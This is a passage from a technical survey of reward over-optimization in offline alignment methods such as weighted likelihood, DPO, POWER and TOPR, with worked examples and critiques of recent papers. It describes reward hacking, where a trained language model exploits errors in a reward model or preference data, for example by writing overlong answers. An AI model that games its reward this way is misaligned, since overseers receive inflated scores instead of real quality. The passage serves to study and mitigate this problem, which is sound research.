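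For Type II, only the third response is good. The starting model gives it a probability of 58%, it loses its single comparison, and DPO reduces its probability to 33%.

Weighted likelihood handles these two cases differently because it depends on how often each response occurs. If the winners have equal weights, a poor response that wins once by luck in 1,000 comparisons gets about 0.1% of the probability. Type I therefore requires a large weight as well as luck. With $\exp(r/0.5)$, a response overrated by 3 points gets 403 times the weight of the others, and its share rises to 29%. Type II is harder to avoid. A good response that appears once in 1,000 has little probability in the weighted data even if its score is correct, and training on that data would worsen a starting model that often produced the response.

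Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, has the same strength and weakness. It chooses the policy that does best against the least favorable reward function that still fits the comparisons reasonably well. In practice, this means adding a likelihood term for the preferred responses, divided by their length. With enough weight on that term, POWER finds the best policy in a Type I example but still fails in the Type II example. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore add "dynamic labels", which gradually move the label of a rarely compared pair toward what the model already predicts, so that the pair stops affecting training. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo of 18.5% after DPO, 29.6% after POWER and 31.5% after POWER with dynamic labels. These scores show that the method works well, but not how much of the improvement came from avoiding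 the two types of error.

### Noise in the weights

Chance errors matter for weighted likelihood even when no response is rare. Suppose a large dataset contains many responses with the same true reward, and the reward model's scores differ from it by random errors that follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The weights are $\exp(r/0.5)=\exp(2r)$. Measuring scores from the true reward, the weighted distribution of scores is proportional to

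$$\exp\Big(-\frac{r^2}{2}\Big)\exp(2r)=e^{2}\exp\Big(-\frac{(r-2)^2}{2}\Big)$$

This is the same bell curve shifted up by 2. A policy that copies the weighted data scores 2 points higher on average than before, but its true reward is unchanged. The policy therefore exploits the reward model while producing only responses that are in its dataset.

The weights also waste most of the data. The measure of effective samples used for the robot experiments gives

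$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{2r}]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}[e^{4r}]}=\frac{(e^{2})^2}{e^{8}}=e^{-4}\approx 1.8\%$$

so 10,000 responses count as about 183. With only a few responses per prompt, there is less room for the score to rise within each prompt. The best of four scores is on average 1.03 points too high, which limits how far reweighting those four can go. The average over the whole dataset can still rise by 2 if prompts with overrated responses count more than others.

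Generalization can protect the policy when the reward model's errors are unrelated to any feature the network can detect. Extra weight on overrated responses then doesn't teach the network which new responses the reward model would overrate, so its new responses score no higher than before, and the main harm is the lost data. Errors that follow a feature such as a confident tone can still carry over to new prompts. A lookup table learns to favor overrated responses on its training prompts, whichever kind of error caused them.

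Real responses also differ in quality. If their true rewards vary independently of the errors, with the same standard deviation of 1, the average score rises by 4 points, of which 2 are real improvement.

The outcome is worse if the reward model is less reliable on bad responses. Suppose half the responses are good, with a true reward of 1 and errors with standard deviation 0.5, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0 and errors with standard deviation 1.5. Weighting by $\exp(r/\beta)$, with $\beta$ again the constant in the weights, gives these averages for the weighted data:

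| Weights | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $\beta=2$ | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| $\beta=1$ | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 4.14 | 0.12 |

Mild weighting helps a little, and $\beta=2$ is the best choice. Stronger weighting selects bad responses with large errors, because they have most of the highest scores. The last row would be much less predictable in a real dataset, because a few bad responses would carry nearly all the weight.

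*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly concludes that best-of-N sampling can lead to reward hacking when scores follow bell curves and the scores of incorrect responses vary widely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the underlying effect a winner's curse. It shows that as selection gets stronger, true reward may rise and then fall, as in the table, but may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

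### What a perfect limit could remove

Dai and colleagues' figures can be used to estimate roughly what share of errors comes from leaving the reward model's support. Averaged over their three runs, the proxy misranked 25.9% of supported pairs and 40.2% of unsupported ones. If a policy wrote only unsupported responses, perfectly limiting it to supported ones would reduce misrankings by 36%, assuming the proxy misranked the new responses at the same 25.9% rate. If only half the policy's original responses were unsupported, the reduction would be 22%.

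The benefit for true reward can be much larger than these percentages. The proxies BSPO trained against misranked a quarter of supported pairs, yet the gold score rose throughout training. The errors inside the support apparently weren't consistent enough for training to exploit. When the researchers corrupted 15% of the proxy's training labels, every method ended with a lower gold score, but BSPO's score still didn't decline during training. Errors on familiar text can be consistent enough to exploit, as the apology example shows. Dai and colleagues assume a well-trained reward model and treat failures of that kind as a separate problem.

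For weighted likelihood, the relevant limit is the dataset itself. A policy that produced only responses from the dataset, in exactly their weighted proportions, would add no errors through generalization but would keep the errors in the weighted data. In the example with equal true rewards, these errors account for the entire 2 points, so the limit removes nothing. In the example of flattery and citation, the limit removes the whole gap between score and true reward. A developer can estimate the errors in the weighted data before training a policy by sampling responses in proportion to their weights and asking people to grade them.

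## Direct preference optimization: offline training that also pushes responses down

Responses can be sampled in proportion to their weights only if no weight is negative. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the comparison method in several experiments above, also trains on a fixed dataset, but it lowers the probability of some responses, which amounts to giving them negative weights. Comparing DPO with weighted likelihood helps distinguish training without new samples from training that only raises the probability of recorded responses, two properties that the support argument tends to merge.

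### The loss and its two weights

DPO starts from the same closed-form optimum as VAR, solved for the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the fact that $\log Z(x)$ cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Each training example contains a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. Define the margin $h$ as the amount by which training has favored the preferred response:

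$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h)$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function from the standard model of human choice. The direction in which training moves the parameters is

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

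This is a weighted-likelihood step with weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta h)$ on the preferred response and the negative of that weight on the rejected one. The weight shrinks as the margin $h$ grows, but slowly when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta=0.1$, it starts at $0.5\beta$ and is still $0.27\beta$ at $h=10$, when the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of about 22,000.

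The four-step claim about weighted likelihood applies to DPO almost unchanged. DPO uses preference labels instead of a separate reward model, and those labels affect training only through recorded pairs. An error in judging an unrecorded response therefore cannot affect the policy. If that were enough to keep a policy near its data, DPO would do so too.

### Where the removed probability goes

Suppose that for some prompt the policy gives the rejected response a probability of 0.6, the preferred one 0.1, and a third response, absent from the dataset, 0.3. We drive the rejected response's probability to zero by lowering only its logit, the number that the softmax turns into a probability. The other two keep their proportions, so the preferred response rises to $0.1/0.4=0.25$ and the unseen one to $0.3/0.4=0.75$. The negative weight moves the 0.6 off the rejected response but does not determine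 where it goes, and here the unseen response gains 45 percentage points while the preferred one gains 15.

The full gradient of the negative term is worse than this, because it also raises the logit of every other response in proportion to that response's current probability. The unseen response therefore becomes more likely relative to the preferred one at every step. If training continued with the negative term alone, the unseen response would end up with all the probability.

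DPO's positive term works against this. In a lookup table, the two terms together raise the preferred response's logit and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, and leave the unseen one's as it was:

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Rejected logit lowered without limit | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| DPO, preferred and rejected now equal | 31% | 31% | 38% |
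| DPO, each logit moved by 2.3 | 74% | 4% | 22% |

With a separate logit for every response, DPO raises the unseen response at first and later lowers it. A network has no separate logits, and the two responses in a pair usually share much of their wording, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. The loss doesn't penalize this, because it depends on the policy only through the ratio of the two probabilities. A policy that gives the preferred response 98%, the rejected one 2% and everything else nothing has a ratio of about 50. So does a policy that gives them 5% and 0.1% and puts the remaining 94.9% on responses outside the dataset. With $\beta=0.1$, both reduce the loss from 0.693 to 0.448. Weighted likelihood on the preferred response would clearly separate them, since its log-probability is about −0.02 under the first policy and −3 under the second.

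In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this for DPO and its relatives. Their smallest example has three responses and two contradictory labels, one preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ and the other $y_2$ to $y_1$. The loss is lowest whenever $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally likely, so (0.5, 0.5, 0) is optimal, and so is a policy with nearly all its probability on $y_3$. Weighted likelihood that counts each winner once has (0.5, 0.5, 0) as its only optimum. They present contradictory labels as a way to meet a condition of the proof, but lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged for any pair, whether or not its labels conflict. For DPO, the contradiction adds a minimum at a finite margin.

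### Longer answers than the data contain

In the log-linear model of flattery and citation, DPO can push a feature beyond its range in the data. Weighted likelihood training stops when the policy's average features equal the weighted averages in the data. The gradient of DPO's margin $h$ is $\phi(y_w)-\phi(y_l)$, because the policy's average features appear in both terms and cancel. If longer answers tend to win, DPO keeps favoring length, however long the policy's answers already are, until the weight on this gradient becomes small.

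DPO can amplify a small bias in the preference data much more than imitating the winners does. Suppose the reference policy's answers have normally distributed lengths with a standard deviation of 14 tokens, and the two answers in every pair differ by 16 tokens, with the longer one winning 60% of the time. Imitating the winners raises the average length by 1.6 tokens. If length is the only feature DPO can use, its optimum multiplies the reference policy by $\exp(\theta\cdot\text{length})$ with $\theta=\log(1.5)/(16\beta)$, which raises the average by $14^2\theta$. That is 10 tokens for $\beta=0.5$, 50 for $\beta=0.1$ and 99 for $\beta=0.05$.

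The measurements of this effect are dated, from 2024 and from small models. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model at those same three values of $\beta$ and sampled 256 answers from each version. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarization data. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average, many of them well outside the range of lengths in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers. A summary twice as long as the average preferred one would be 2.7 standard deviations above that average. Du and colleagues later saw a similar doubling with DPO but not with VAR.

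Park and colleagues also examined DPO's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which takes the place of a reward model's score. It had little or no relation to length on the recorded responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the policy's own answers. The simple model above does not predict this contrast, and part of it may come from the wider range of lengths in the policy's answers. Still, the pattern resembles the reply's description of a bias that appears mainly outside the data.

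The extra length did little to improve quality. In one run, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer. When the researchers added a length penalty to the loss, the win rate rose steadily and ended higher, even though GPT-4 tends to favor long answers.

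### Over-optimization without a reward model

Responses also drift in ways other than length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ and three losses. The losses were DPO, IPO (identity preference optimization, which trains toward a fixed margin) and SLiC, which is zero once the margin is large enough. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with weak regularization usually did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. A length penalty did not stop the decline. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

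Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is not well defined for methods without a separate reward model, so a falling win rate doesn't by itself show that probability moved to unseen responses. They used a toy problem to test whether probability moves this way. A small network chose among three actions at each step, and the dataset contained one preference between two sequences. They first trained the network to imitate the preferred sequence. When they then trained it with each of the three losses, the probability of both sequences in the dataset fell, and some sequences outside it gained substantial probability.

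A fall in the preferred responses' probability is not always a bad sign. Developers often train the reference policy on the preferred responses first. If the policy already matches their distribution, no other policy can give them a higher average log-probability, so any change to the policy's distribution must lower the average. In the summarization experiments, performance improved as this average began to fall, and declined only after it had fallen further.

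Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that online training did better than offline training, even though it relied on a faulty proxy to judge new responses. They labeled the responses in four datasets with a preference model of 11 billion parameters, which stood in for human judgment. Offline training applied the IPO loss to these pairs. Online training applied the same loss to pairs sampled from the current policy and labeled by a smaller preference model trained on the same data. Most policies had 770 million parameters.

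Both kinds of training eventually over-optimized. But at the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets, even though the researchers tuned the offline runs more extensively. A likely reason is that an online method samples any response that becomes common, so the preference model can evaluate it and training can lower its probability again. Offline training has no such check on responses missing from the dataset.

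Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and used them as a fixed dataset. The offline policies now trained on the same responses as the online policy, but improved little, except on one dataset of chatbot comparisons. Training on pairs written by the strong final policies did not help much either. The timing of the examples apparently mattered more than which responses they covered. In all these experiments, the winning responses in the original data became less likely, most clearly in the offline runs.

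### Importance sampling and other corrections

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to DPO's regularization. Near the start of training, the loss contains a penalty proportional to the average of $h^2$. If the current policy generates the pairs, the gradient of this penalty matches that of the KL divergence from the reference policy, apart from a constant. If the reference policy generates them, the two gradients stop matching as the current policy moves away from the reference. Nguyen and colleagues single out one part of the gradient that lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, though another part partly offsets it. The whole penalty measures how unevenly the policy has changed the log-probabilities of reference responses. On a finite dataset, the penalty is therefore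 zero for a policy that makes every recorded response a thousand times less likely.

Their correction multiplies each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

with a cap to prevent extreme values. For the policy above that gives the two responses 5% and 0.1%, the factor is $0.5\times0.0017$, or less than a thousandth. The pair almost stops affecting training once the policy rarely writes either response. Nguyen and colleagues report that this reduces over-optimization, especially when regularization is weak. Their theorem assumes that the policy and the reference have the same support, and the correction still needs recorded responses to work on. It can stop the data from pushing the policy further away, but a factor near zero does little to bring the policy back.

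Other recent methods use pessimism, which means distrusting conclusions that the data support poorly. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) reports that DPO performed best on summarization and assistant tasks with strong KL regularization, and proposes pessimistic training objectives as a less restrictive alternative. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them in a way that favors responses the policies agree on. An unseen response that gained probability in only one policy would then get little weight in the combined policy.

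### Why dropping the negative examples gives a stable objective

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain the effect of the sign more directly. Suppose correct responses have a reward of 1 and incorrect ones −1, and a policy $\mu$ produced the data. Using the reward as a fixed weight means maximizing

$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

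The second part grows without limit as a rejected response's probability goes to zero, which is the problem Du and colleagues pointed out with negative weights. In the example with starting probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6, raising the preferred response's probability to 1 would add 0.23 to the objective. Lowering the rejected response's probability to one in a million would add 8, and lowering it to one in a trillion would add 16. Training can therefore increase the objective more by continuing to suppress a response that has practically disappeared than by learning the preferred one.

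Without the incorrect responses, only the first sum remains. This is ordinary weighted likelihood, so the objective is bounded and training has a fixed target, the distribution of correct responses in the data. DPO is in between. Its loss cannot go below zero, but it can keep decreasing as the rejected response's log-probability goes to minus infinity.

Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, keeps the negative examples but multiplies each one's weight by $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, capped at 1, so the push against a response fades as the policy stops producing it. In the example, suppressing the rejected response completely can now add only 0.6 to the objective.

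The experiments compared the methods on grade-school mathematics, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 16 sampled solutions to each training problem. With fixed negative weights and no KL penalty, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs lacked a readable final answer. Training on correct solutions alone was stable but clearly less accurate than TOPR. TOPR did best when correct solutions made up about 10% to 20% of the total weight, so dropping the negative examples discards useful information. Because the reward was a check of the final answer, these runs show which objectives are stable, but not which ones would lead a model to exploit a faulty reward model.

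### What the sign of the weights explains

Weighted likelihood and DPO both train on a fixed dataset without new scores, but DPO can move most of the model's probability to unseen responses without increasing its loss. Training offline therefore does little by itself to prevent this shift. In weighted likelihood with positive weights, the loss increases whenever the recorded responses lose probability as a group. The bound derived for VAR follows from this property, though it is loose for long responses.

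The experiments do not fully isolate the effect of negative weights. Du and colleagues' comparison of answer lengths comes closest, but VAR also differs from DPO in using numerical scores instead of pairs. Tang and colleagues found that the gap between online and offline training persisted with losses that do not contrast two responses. Removing the negative term may therefore keep a policy closer to its data without making it as good as one trained online, which would fit the modest gains from positive weights on dialogue data. A cleaner test would train on one set of pairs, vary a multiplier on the rejected term between 0 and 1, and measure how much probability leaves the data and how human ratings change.

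### Conservative DPO before online training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that keeping a policy closer to its reference during offline training made it a less safe starting point for online training. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value penalizes departures from the reference more, and then trained each version online against a proxy reward from an ensemble of three learned reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each. The true reward was the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They measured damage as the gap between proxy and true reward, added up over the online run.

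| DPO's $\beta$ | Damage during online training | Distance from the reward models' training data | Disagreement among the reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | about 0.175 | about 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | not stated | about 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | about 0.163 | about 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues propose that a high $\beta$ narrows the range of responses, and that online training then exploits the reward models' disagreement about that range. Their measurements support this only weakly. Entropy after DPO was almost the same in all three versions, between 0.81 and 0.82. Disagreement rose by 3% between the two higher values of $\beta$, while damage more than tripled. They also conclude that the conservative policy's responses leave the reward models' training distribution, but the measured distance from that distribution fell. In their proof of the narrowing, they instead derive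 that entropy rises with $\beta$ or stays level, and they omit a term that vanishes only if the reference policy is uniform.

With only three conditions, the damage would come out in this order one time in six even if $\beta$ had no effect. The paper reports a single figure for each condition, with no standard error, and most of the increase comes from one condition. The curve used to recommend a best value of $\beta$, about 1.08, has three adjustable constants, so it fits three points exactly, as Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge. The strength of the KL penalty in the online stage also depended on $\beta$, so the runs differed in more than their starting points. All the runs used the same policy model and the same task.

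Sahoo and colleagues use "pessimism" in their title to mean a high $\beta$. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain, with an effective reward of $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(-r/\beta)]$. If two equally trusted reward models give a response rewards of 1 and 3, the effective reward with $\beta=1$ is 1.57, below the average of 2. The results of Sahoo and colleagues are not evidence against this kind of pessimism.

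These results also do not apply directly to weighted likelihood. A high $\beta$ there makes the weights nearly equal, so the policy imitates the whole dataset, including the bad responses, whereas DPO with a high $\beta$ stays near the reference policy. The damage also arose in the online stage, when the reward models were scoring new responses. Khalifa and colleagues saw something similar with filtered data, where a few hacks had almost no visible effect until online training began. Testing whether positive weights give a safer start would require running the same online stage from checkpoints trained by weighted likelihood, with the same online KL penalty and several random seeds for each.
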